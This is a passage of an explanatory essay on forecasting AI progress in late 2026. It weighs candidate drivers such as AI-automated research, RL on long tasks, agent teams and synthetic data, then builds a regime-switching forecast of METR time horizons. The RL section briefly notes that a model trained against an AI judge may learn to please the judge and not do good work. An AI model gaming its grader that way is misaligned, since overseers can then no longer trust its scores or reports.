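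AI assistance with research may be better modelled as shortening the gaps between drivers than as another driver with its own ceiling, because it could help researchers find new methods sooner. In the earlier stack of S-curves, halving the gap from two years to one would double the pace to an order of magnitude a year.

There have been four field-wide changes since 2012, which implies a new driver about every three and a half years. At that rate, each driver would have to lengthen METR's time horizons about 3,000-fold to sustain roughly their current pace of growth, unless older drivers continued to contribute.

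## What could drive progress next

The next main driver may already exist as a small experiment. Reinforcement learning (RL) on language models did for years before it produced o1. Forecasters can compare the candidates by asking the same four questions about each:

1. Does it work at small scale, and does the gain hold up as researchers scale it?
2. How much can companies increase it before it reaches a known limit?
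3. Can they afford to?
4. Does it improve abilities that it was not tuned for?

In late 2024, RL would have passed the first three tests. OpenAI's chart showed steady gains, RL used a small share of training compute, and DeepSeek soon showed that RL could cost as little as $1 million. RL's gains outside mathematics and programming are still in dispute. Pretraining failed the third test in early 2025 but recovered within about a year, so a candidate that costs too much today may still drive progress later.

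### AI systems that do AI research

AI agents can write code, run experiments and suggest ideas, which helps researchers improve pretraining, RL and everything else sooner.

The best evidence is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026. METR estimates that benchmark progress has been 1.9 times faster since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Its guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration is highly uncertain. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised by an overall speed-up of 1.3 or 3 times. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. Lorica notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic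 redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why AI must have sped up researchers by much more than twofold if it has doubled the pace of progress. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that training compute grows fourfold a year and that better methods are worth another sixfold. At those rates, doubling the combined pace without faster growth in training compute requires methods to improve about 2.8 times as fast. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labor and experiment compute matter equally, a 2.8-fold speed-up from labor alone takes 2.8², or about eight times as much labor. Cotra raises this to roughly tenfold to account for the easy ideas that researchers have already used up. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

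Other evidence suggests a smaller effect. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers each produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that if the code is as good as it used to be, this increase implies coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output. In Cotra's model, doubling labor would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. Kwa's figure is a minimum, so the two estimates can both be right, but the code figures alone do not show that AI has doubled the pace of progress. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

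### How much of the credit belongs to compute

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but not faster growth in the compute that researchers use for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this second kind of growth brings AI's share below half. The argument uses a formula from Greenblatt, in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

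labor^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI makes researchers K times as productive, they have K times as many ideas to test, so a sensible company also gives them K times as much compute. Progress then becomes K times faster. On a logarithmic scale, labor accounts for 55% of the speedup and compute for 45%. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, divides METR's 80% in that proportion, attributing 44% to AI and 36% to research compute. The remaining 20% is unexplained.

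Interviews with Anthropic's staff give this some support. One researcher told METR that people can "spam 10 ideas" to see which work, and another said ideas and compute were the only remaining bottlenecks. But Tadepalli assumes that extra compute costs no more per unit than the compute Anthropic already has. If each doubling made further compute 2.5 times as expensive, Anthropic would buy less of it and AI's share would return to about 80%.

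Anthropic would also have needed a lot of extra compute. Josh You found in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that its total spending on compute has grown about fourfold a year, reaching nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If research compute normally grew at the same rate, it would have to grow 11-fold in a year to become 2.8 times larger than usual, and research's share of the total would have to almost triple. Anthropic may have managed part of that. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, its revenue has grown about tenfold a year, so it could afford to buy compute faster than before.

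The percentages also depend on what counts as a cause. If Anthropic bought the extra compute only because AI had given its researchers more to test, AI could get credit for the whole gain. But a forecaster needs to know whether research compute can keep growing as fast as AI labor. If it can't, each further improvement in AI labor will speed up progress by less. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs publish how they allocate compute. A few years of such figures from before and after October 2025 would largely settle the dispute.

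### What OpenAI's agents can finish

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often the company's agents complete research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs models for users.

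These rates cover only the tasks researchers chose to give to agents, so they don't mean AI can do nearly half of OpenAI's research. Running the agents is also expensive. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports agent bills of up to $23,000 a day for a single researcher, about the cost of 29 people working eight hours at $100 an hour. OpenAI still considers humans central to AI development.

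OpenAI nevertheless expects AI to find new methods. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, it suggested that AI could conceivably bring many advances in pretraining in quick succession as soon as 2027, as it has in mathematics. Pretraining is harder for AI than mathematics in one respect, because a computer can check a proof with little computation, while a new training method may need a large, expensive training run before anyone knows whether it works.

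Whether AI can keep accelerating its own development depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Suppose each generation of AI makes research 1.5 times as fast, and the first generation takes 12 months. If each generation takes 1.3 times as much work as the last, the next three take 10.4, 9.0 and 7.8 months, and progress keeps speeding up. If each takes 1.8 times as much work, they take 14.4, 17.3 and 20.7 months. Experts disagree wildly about which case is closer to the truth, according to *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Genewein and colleagues expect that some obstacle would eventually slow even explosive growth, producing an S-curve, but they do not know when.

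### RL on long tasks and tasks without automatic checks

Companies have mostly used RL on problems that a model can attempt in minutes and a program can grade. They could extend it to projects that take hours or days. They could also extend it to work such as essays or business plans, with another model grading each attempt against a list of criteria.

There is some evidence that models can be trained on tasks that are hard to check automatically. When an OpenAI model reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei pointed out that the contest requires proofs several pages long, which are hard to check automatically. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, reported the same month that its Kimi K2 model had learned partly from its own judgments of its writing. Moonshot kept those judgments accurate by also training the model's judging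 on problems with checkable answers. However, proofs are still right or wrong, and a model that judges mathematics reliably may judge essays poorly.

Training a model on long tasks is slow. A company can run 1,000 rounds of training one after another in a week if each attempt takes ten minutes, but needs almost 14 months if each takes ten hours. Companies can start new attempts before the old ones finish, but the model then learns from attempts by an out-of-date version of itself. Each attempt still yields little information, as Ord calculated.

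The judge is a worse problem on tasks without automatic checks. A model trained hard to score well may learn to produce what the judge scores highly instead of good work. Human experts could catch this, but they are slow and expensive. OpenAI's higher success rates on longer research tasks are encouraging but do not show how much of the improvement came from RL.

### Learning from deployment

A model's parameters normally stay fixed after training. It can read notes from earlier sessions, but it does not get better at a job by doing it. In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* that this was a major obstacle to useful AI, because people become valuable employees mainly by learning from months of feedback.

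Cursor tested a narrow form of this kind of learning on the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. It trained the model with RL on programmers' decisions to accept or ignore suggestions and released updated versions several times a day. In September 2025 Cursor reported that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions and that programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so they accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). The model had mainly learned when not to make a suggestion, which is useful but much narrower than learning a job.

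Popular products provide plenty of feedback, so the method has room to grow. But most jobs do not produce a clear signal within seconds; a manager may learn only months later that a report was wrong. Models also tend to lose old skills as they learn new ones. And a company that lets a model learn from one customer's private data has to keep that data from reaching another customer. Keeping a separate version for each customer would prevent this but make the model more expensive to run. Nobody has publicly shown that learning this way improves a model's general ability.

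### Large teams of agents

In a team of AI agents, one agent divides a job among several others, which work at the same time and report back. Some teams also have agents that criticize or compare results. Genewein and colleagues treat large collectives of agents as one of four possible paths to AI more capable than large human organizations. They cite a system in which agents compare hypotheses about new uses for drugs in tournaments.

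In June 2025, Anthropic reported that a team of agents led by Claude Opus 4 scored 90% higher than Opus 4 working alone on its internal test of research questions. Teams used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while single agents used about four times as many. On a separate test of finding information online, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the benefit of a team therefore seems to come from using more compute for inference, so a forecaster who counts teams and longer answers as separate drivers will count some of the gains twice.

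Teams have a speed advantage over a single long answer, but steps that have to happen in order limit it, just as they limit the gain from adding computer cores. Cotra makes the same point about people, since ten researchers do not get ten times as much valuable work done per hour as one. Anthropic found that most programming tasks were harder to divide than research questions.

Cost is less of an obstacle. Redwood Research found that agents cost 3% as much as a human, so a company could put about 30 of them on a job before the team cost as much as one person.

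### Better or synthetic training data

Companies can improve pretraining text by choosing it more carefully or having models write it. Patel and Han's experiments suggest that better text has saved more compute than better model design. But Epoch AI warns that changing some doubtful statistical assumptions could shift existing estimates of software progress almost tenfold.

Better training data could greatly reduce the compute a model needs. DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched two families of models from 2023 on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, with roughly a tenth of the compute. A forum comment titled *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* points out that nothing obvious in Gopher's method explains this. The two newer families used the same public collection of text, while Gopher used DeepMind's own, so data is a natural explanation, though a single test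 is not enough to prove it.

Text written by models could also stretch a limited supply of training text. Moonshot trained an early version of Kimi K2 on the same factual text ten times, and it answered about 24% of questions correctly on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge. When Moonshot instead had a model reword the text in ten different ways and trained on each version once, the score rose to about 29%. Rewording helps a model absorb facts already in the text, but to create new knowledge, a model has to solve problems or run experiments, and something has to check the results before they go into the training text. The supply of good synthetic data therefore depends on the same checks that limit RL.

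### New architectures

An architecture is the design of the network, and a better one can lower loss or reduce the compute needed for long tasks. Most recent changes have kept the transformer and modified its parts. One is the sparse mixture of experts, which splits part of the model into many sub-networks and uses only a few for each token, so a company can build a much larger model without needing much more compute to run it. The same forum comment lists designs with 384 of these sub-networks, and puts the gain from Muon, a new method for adjusting a model's parameters during training, at about twofold. If better methods have the same effect as multiplying compute by three to six each year, a twofold gain equals five to eight months of progress at that rate.

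Neither Muon nor several more improvements of its size would count as a new driver. A replacement for the transformer might, but the first test is unreliable for judging one, because a design whose advantage grows with scale, as the transformer's did, can look unimpressive in a small experiment. Companies have also built their chips and software around transformers, so a rival design has to outperform transformers by enough to justify rebuilding both. No public result from 2025 or 2026 shows a rival with that large an advantage at the frontier.

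### How well observers named the last driver

Several people correctly predicted before OpenAI released o1 in September 2024 that reasoning or search would matter.

| Date | Statement | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that neither larger language models nor rewards would be enough for human-level AI, and proposed models that learn how the world works | Rewards became the next main driver, applied to language models |
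| May 2023 | OpenAI researchers showed in *Let's Verify Step by Step* that grading each step of a solution worked better than grading only the answer | DeepSeek-R1 succeeded by grading the answer |
| June 2023 | Demis Hassabis told Wired that Google DeepMind's Gemini would combine language models with strengths of AlphaGo | The first Gemini, in December 2023, was not a reasoning model |
| July 2023 | Noam Brown joined OpenAI to generalize the methods that had let AI systems think before acting in poker and other games | OpenAI released o1 14 months later |
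| June 2024 | Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness* that a little RL might let models think productively for far longer | OpenAI released o1 three months later |

Brown's and Aschenbrenner's forecasts came closest. Brown was about to work on the method, and Aschenbrenner had recently left OpenAI, so both probably knew more than outsiders. Hassabis had the right general idea but was early. The work on grading steps identified the right problem but proposed the wrong solution.

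The table makes prediction look easier than it was, because it leaves out most of the wrong guesses. In 2023, for example, many people expected rapid progress from AutoGPT, a program that prompted GPT-4 to set its own tasks, but it rarely finished anything difficult. It was even harder to predict that an old driver would return. In December 2024, Sutskever told a conference that pretraining as people knew it would end, and named agents, synthetic data and inference compute as possible successors, but 14 months later pretraining began to improve quickly at OpenAI.

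A forecaster in late 2026 should therefore give some weight to what companies hire people to work on, and less weight to anyone's account of exactly how that work will succeed. None of these statements would have justified a precise date.

### Whether progress needs a new driver

Some people who expect very capable AI soon do not expect a new driver. Companies might get there by continuing with pretraining, RL and longer answers, especially if AI finds improvements to all three. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 13, 2026), Patel instead expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because AI advanced so quickly in mathematics. If Patel is right, it matters less whether AI built with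 today's methods can learn on the job, because that AI could look for methods that make it possible.

Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In a debate that Patel published two weeks later, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. In 2025 Erdil and Matthew Barnett had argued that research depends on much more than abstract reasoning, so AI that could fully automate research could also do most other jobs.

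The two dates are closer than they look, since full automation includes physical work and Patel's forecast for 2030 is about expertise. Patel and Erdil disagree mainly about whether success in mathematics will carry over to subjects where results are slow, expensive or hard to judge. OpenAI's figures support Erdil's view of AI research today, because agents still fail at most of the harder engineering tasks. But success rates on tasks of two to four hours doubled in seven months, which supports Patel's view of where AI research is heading.

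### The candidates compared

The ratings below are judgments about public evidence as of late 2026. They are not estimates of how likely each candidate is to become the main driver, partly because the candidates overlap. For example, AI systems that do research could improve any of the other five, and better automatic judges would help both RL and synthetic data.

| Candidate | Works at small scale | Room to grow | Affordable | Gains beyond tuned tasks | Main bottleneck |
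|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI research by AI | Yes, with human direction | Large, if ideas do not get harder too quickly | Yes for leading labs | Probably, through better models | Research compute and judgment |
| RL on long or hard-to-check tasks | Partly | Large | Uncertain, as attempts are long | Some signs | Reliable judges and slow attempts |
| Learning from deployment | Only in narrow products | Large | Uncertain | Not shown | Clear feedback, forgetting and privacy |
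| Large teams of agents | Yes, on work that divides well | About 30 agents before cost matches a person's | Yes for valuable work | Varies with the task | Work that has to happen in order |
| Better or synthetic data | Yes | Unknown at the frontier | Yes | Yes for general text, less clear for synthetic text | Checking new material |
| New architectures | Modest gains so far | Unknown | Costly to test at scale | Likely, if one succeeds | Small tests can miss gains that appear at scale |

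## Building a forecast that allows for a change of driver

A forecaster can allow for a change of driver by listing a few possible rates of progress and estimating the chance of moving from one to another. METR's time horizons had reached 27 hours by November 2026. From there, this method gives a median of about 220 hours a year later, with an 80% range of about 80 to 620 hours. A single trend line gives a higher median of 272 hours and a range of 136 to 544 hours, which is too narrow.

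### How regime-switching models work

A regime is a period in which one average pace of growth holds. The economist James Hamilton introduced regime-switching models in 1989 to describe recessions. Hamilton (2016), in *Macroeconomic Regimes and Regime Shifts*, gives the simplest version:

growth this quarter = average growth in the current regime + random error

The economy is in one of two regimes, expansion or recession, and each has its own average growth rate. Nobody observes the regime directly, because one bad quarter could be a recession or bad luck. A table of transition probabilities gives the chance of moving from each regime to the other. In the United States, output grew by an average of 4.5% a year during expansions, and 95% of expansion quarters were followed by another. At that rate, an expansion lasts 20 quarters on average.

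The model estimates the regime with Bayes' rule. Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that the economy is expanding, and the next growth figure is four times as likely in a recession as in an expansion. The forecaster multiplies 0.9 by 1 and 0.1 by 4, then divides each product by their sum, 1.3. The chance of an expansion falls to 69%. Hamilton has published recession probabilities from such a model every quarter since 2005, and they have matched the official recession dates well, but they come a quarter late because the method needs one more growth figure. Free software can fit these models, and statsmodels' *Markov switching autoregression models* reproduces Hamilton's original one.

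Unlike a recession, a new driver of AI progress may bring a pace that nobody has seen before. Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann (2004), in *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks*, deal with this by assuming that the growth rates of past and future regimes come from a common distribution. If growth rates were similar across past regimes, the next one will probably be similar too, but the more they varied, the wider the forecast range has to be. This method forecast US Treasury bill rates better than methods that ignore future breaks, particularly over long periods.

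Hamilton also describes models in which the chance of a switch depends on something observable. For AI, this could be the share of training compute used for reinforcement learning (RL), which limits how long an RL catch-up can last.

### Forecasting after a break

Pesaran and colleagues cite the econometricians Clements and Hendry, who consider breaks the main source of forecast failure. The most damaging kind is a shift in the average of the quantity being forecast. A model that leaves out a relevant cause can still forecast about as well as it fitted the past if that cause's effects average out. But if average growth shifts from 6 points a year to 12, a model that predicts 6 will be too low every year until someone changes it. If growth only becomes more erratic, the errors get larger, but some forecasts are too high and others too low.

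Forecasters can allow for a change of driver by starting each forecast from the latest reading, as Farmer and Lafond did with technology costs. After a one-off jump of 10 points, a forecaster who does this is wrong once, while one who keeps extending the old line is wrong by 10 points every time. But any luck in the latest reading also carries forward. For example, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours fell to about 7 hours when METR left out its public tasks.

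The forecaster also has to decide how much old data to use when estimating the pace. *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) shows that using only data from after the break is often a mistake. Older data bias the estimate towards the old pace but make it less noisy. They are worth including when the break was small, when the data became noisier after it, or when few readings have come in since. Pesaran and Timmermann suggest at least two to three readings for each number the forecaster has to estimate. A straight line has two such numbers, so it needs readings from at least four to six models.

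When the date and size of a break are uncertain, they suggest averaging forecasts based on different periods. This would have worked well for METR's time horizons. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) gives doubling times of about 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days for the longer record. GPT-5, released that August, had a horizon of about 3.5 hours on METR's revised tasks. Extending that horizon to November 2026 at the three rates gives about 40, 21 and 17 hours, and using the average of the three growth rates gives 24 hours. METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours. This is only one case, and METR had changed its tasks again by then.

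### Why the switching rates need judgement

Economists can estimate Hamilton's model from decades of quarterly data that include many recessions. METR's record starts in 2019 and contains only one clear change of pace. A model with three regimes has ten unknowns: three growth rates, the size of the random error and six transition probabilities. A computer would return values for all ten, but one observed switch cannot determine six probabilities. Hamilton warns that the usual statistical tests for the number of regimes are unreliable even with plenty of data.

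The formula that Pesaran and colleagues use for the chance of staying in the latest regime shows how much depends on prior opinion. Its average value is

(a + n) / (a + n + b + 1)

Here n is the number of periods the regime has lasted, and a and b represent the forecaster's prior beliefs. The faster pace in METR's data has lasted about eight quarters. With a and b both set to 1, for a forecaster with almost no prior opinion, the chance that it ends is 18% a quarter. With a set to 9, for a forecaster who believed that regimes have a 10% chance of ending each quarter, the same data give a chance of about 11%.

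A forecaster should therefore choose the switching rates openly, give a reason for each, and check how much the result changes with different ones.

### A forecast from 27 hours

The forecast starts from the 27-hour horizon and 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026. It uses three regimes:

| Regime | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Probability in November 2026 |
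|---|---|---|---|
| Current pace | 3.6 months | 10-fold | 80% |
| Slower pace | 7 months | 3.3-fold | 20% |
| New driver | 1.8 months | 102-fold | 0% |

The slower pace is METR's long-run trend from 2019 to 2025. It gets a 20% starting probability because a slowdown that began in the summer of 2026 would barely show in the data yet. The doubling time roughly halved in 2024, so the new-driver regime assumes that it halves again.

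The next table gives the chance of moving from the regime on the left to each of the others within a year.

| From | To current pace | To slower pace | To new driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current pace | 67% | 23% | 10% |
| Slower pace | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| New driver | 50% | 0% | 50% |

These numbers are judgements, but most have some basis. The current pace is about two years old, so Lindy's law gives it a one-in-three chance of ending within a year. Two of the four field-wide driver switches since 2012 led to clearly faster progress, which means such switches happened at a rate of about 13% a year. The table uses 10% because the period starts with one of those two switches, which inflates the rate. The remaining 23% is the chance of a slowdown. A new driver has an even chance of losing its extra speed within a year because companies can quickly use up the room to expand it. If a new driver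 replaces an old one and the doubling time stays at 3.6 months, the forecast counts that as the current pace continuing.

To keep the calculation short, suppose that any switch happens halfway through the year. There are then six possible paths:

| First six months | Next six months | Probability | Horizon in November 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current pace | Current pace | 53.6% | 272 hours |
| Current pace | Slower pace | 18.4% | 155 hours |
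| Current pace | New driver | 8% | 864 hours |
| Slower pace | Slower pace | 16% | 89 hours |
| Slower pace | Current pace | 2% | 155 hours |
| Slower pace | New driver | 2% | 493 hours |

For example, the third path has a probability of 0.8 × 0.1, or 8%. The horizon doubles 1.67 times in the first half of the year and 3.33 times in the second, for a total of five doublings, so it grows from 27 hours to 864 hours.

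The measured horizon will not fall exactly on any of these paths, because of test errors and the timing of releases. The forecast assumes that the measured horizon will be within a factor of two of the true path 80% of the time. Spreading each outcome by this amount and adding up the probabilities gives the results below. The two-year forecast applies the transition table again halfway through the second year.

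| Forecast | Median | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| One year, single trend line | 272 hours | 136 to 544 hours |
| One year, with switching | about 220 hours | 80 to 620 hours |
| One year, switching rates doubled | about 210 hours | 80 to 820 hours |
| Two years, single trend line | 2,740 hours | 1,370 to 5,490 hours |
| Two years, with switching | about 1,900 hours | 310 to 15,000 hours |

Over one year, allowing for a change of driver mostly lowers the bottom of the forecast range, because a slowdown is fairly likely and a faster new driver appears in only a tenth of cases. The range runs from two to about 15 weeks of a skilled person's work, at 40 hours a week.

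Doubling the switching rates raises the chance of leaving the current pace within a year from 33% to 66%. The top of the range rises by about a third, but the bottom stays near 80 hours because even a full year at the slower pace leads to 89 hours. The median hardly changes because the added slow and fast paths roughly cancel out.

The methods differ much more over two years. The top of the single-line range is still only four times the bottom, because the range accounts for scatter around the line but not for the chance that its slope changes. When the forecast allows for a change of driver, the top is almost 50 times the bottom. The top of this wider range depends heavily on the new driver's assumed doubling time of 1.8 months, the least certain number in the forecast.

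All of these figures refer to METR's measured horizons. ErnestScribbler considers it possible that those are too high by a factor of 2.3. If they all are, the predicted growth still holds, but 220 measured hours would mean fewer than 100 hours of real work. The forecast also applies mainly to software, because Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check.

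### How published models treat a change of driver

The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, predicts when AI will be able to do all the coding at a leading AI company. It extends METR's time-horizon trend, then adjusts for slower growth in compute and staff, for AI's help with research, and for the possibility that each doubling is easier than the last. The model runs many simulations with different values for these inputs.

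The December 2025 version does not model the arrival of a new driver as a separate event. One of its creators, Daniel Kokotajlo, asked in the accompanying post whether to "model new paradigms as a % chance per year of changing the slope", which is what a regime-switching model does. He leaned towards seeing the recent speed-up as a temporary RL catch-up, so he expected growth to slow. The forecast depends heavily on this choice, since Kokotajlo's settings gave 2034 for full automation of coding with plain exponential growth at the model's usual pace, and 2030 with the four-month doubling time seen since companies expanded RL.

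Critics objected that the model could wrongly treat this catch-up as a lasting trend. Eli Lifland, another of its creators, replied that a doubling time of 5.5 months, slower than the recent trend, already allowed for that. His reply only partly answers the objection. Starting from 27 hours, a 5.5-month doubling time gives about 120 hours after a year. That is too low if the fast pace continues and too high if growth has already slowed. The simulations cover both cases by drawing different doubling times, but a forecaster also needs to allow for the fast pace ending partway through the forecast period.

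The slowdown did not show up in the next quarter's data. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened Kokotajlo's estimate of the doubling time to 4 months and Lifland's to 4.5. Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. New METR results were part of the reason, but Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thought automation would require from three years to one.

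Thomas Kwa's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (METR, 2026) presents a model with 8 adjustable numbers, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Kwa points out that a single setting in the larger model, how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon gets, can move the date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. His model leaves out time horizons and assumes that software was becoming five times as efficient each year in early 2026. It has no separate term for new drivers. Kwa notes that companies have already scaled up several methods and that one or two more could keep progress going, so the model's steady growth partly assumes that companies will find new methods.

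In a later update, AI Futures Project added two other ways to estimate the date, one based on revenue and one on how much AI speeds up coding. Kokotajlo's median settings for the coding method are a twofold speed-up now, a doubling of the speed-up minus one every five months, and a 20-fold speed-up at full automation. The speed-up minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. All three methods gave similar dates, which is mildly reassuring. But the same few people chose the settings for each, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured results they already believed.

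### Common errors

Forecasters often count a new driver twice. The 3.6-month doubling time already includes the effects of RL, the return of pretraining gains and AI's help with research. Someone who starts from 272 hours and multiplies by ten for AI-assisted research gets 2,720 hours, but much of that gain may already be in the trend. The long-run trend has the same problem, because it covers several earlier changes of driver. An extra gain belongs in the forecast only if it would make progress faster than it is now.

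Another error is to draw a new trend after every release. Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon came about two and a half months after Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours. A trend drawn through those two points has the horizon doubling roughly every two months and would have reached more than 200 hours by November 2026, when METR reported up to 27. Starting from the latest reading can be sensible, but one pair of models is far too little data to estimate the pace.

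Forecasters also keep one growth rate for far too long. Adding regimes is not enough to solve this, because horizons would still become billions of times longer after ten years under the transition table above. A long forecast also needs limits on inputs. In Kwa's model, for example, compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, after which its growth gradually slows to 1.25-fold a year in 2058.

### Signals and updates

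A forecaster should decide in advance which evidence would change the probabilities. The revenue thresholds are those Kokotajlo set for 2026, and the others are suggestions.

| Signal | Points to a slower pace | Points to a lasting or faster pace |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time across a full year of new models | More than 5 months | Less than 2.5 months |
| Cost of tasks near the time horizon | Rises well above 3% of a person's cost | Stays near 3% while horizons grow |
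| Coding speed-up from AI | Stops growing | Speed-up minus one doubles in under 5 months |
| Revenue of leading AI companies | Grows twofold a year or less | Grows fourfold a year or more |
| Tasks without automatic checks | No faster progress | Progress speeds up on tasks that companies have not trained on |

None of these is conclusive alone. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, for example, the estimated coding speed-up from AI rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, but a constant bias would not produce such fast growth. However, the surveys covered different groups, and the earlier one included only heavy users of the company's coding tool.

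Slower progress despite more AI labor would suggest that companies lack the compute to test their ideas. Davidson argues that the recent doubling in the speed of research rules out the strongest versions of this compute limit, but not one that takes effect later. Repeating METR's assessment of Anthropic would help check for a later limit, particularly if Anthropic redacted less of the evidence.

Quarterly updates are frequent enough, and AI Futures Project has tentatively adopted that schedule. Each quarter, the forecaster should add the new results and update the probability of each regime. The forecaster should keep the growth rates and the transition table fixed for a year unless METR changes its tasks, because revising everything at once makes it easy to explain away a wrong forecast.

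A single reading should usually change a forecast little. Suppose METR's best horizon in May 2027 is 49 hours, the value the slower pace predicts. The current pace predicts 86 hours, but errors of up to a factor of two are common, so a reading of 49 hours is only 1.7 times as likely under the slower pace as under the current one. The probability that growth had already slowed in November would rise from 20% to 30%.

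More data can widen a forecast's range. The AI Futures Project expects a year of new evidence to reduce its uncertainty on average, but says the uncertainty could grow if progress is slower than expected, because the possible dates would then spread over more years.

### Scoring the forecast

A forecast needs to be precise enough to be proved wrong. *METR Time Horizons* predicted in early 2026 that growth would "likely" return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. People could score that prediction if it gave a probability and a threshold, such as a 60% chance that METR's doubling time for models released in 2027 exceeds five months.

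The worked switching forecast gives an 85% chance that METR's best measured horizon for a public model will exceed 100 hours in November 2027, and a 15% chance that it will exceed 500. The single trend line gives 97% and 13%. One way to compare them is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the result (1 for yes, 0 for no), where lower is better. If the horizon reaches 200 hours, the switching forecast scores 0.02 on the 100-hour question and the trend line scores 0.001. If it reaches only 90 hours, the switching forecast scores 0.72 and the trend line 0.94, so the switching forecast gains more when the trend breaks than it loses when the trend holds.

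One result cannot show whether the probabilities were right, since an 80% range should miss one time in five. A forecaster learns more by making the same kind of forecast every quarter, for several measures, and checking how often the ranges contain the results. For its scenario *AI 2027*, AI Futures Project instead compares the predicted pace of many developments with the actual pace. It most recently estimated that developments are happening at about 70% to 90% of the predicted pace. This comparison shows whether a forecast is generally too fast or too slow, but the result depends on which developments the group includes and how it averages them.

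The forecaster should also write down what happens to the forecast if conditions change. AI Futures Project now assumes in its forecasts that AI develops as fast as is technically possible, so a government-ordered pause would not count as a miss. METR might also change its tasks again or stop measuring horizons, because long tasks may become too expensive to build and test, as Kokotajlo worries. A matching forecast for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), made on the same day, could still be scored if that happened.
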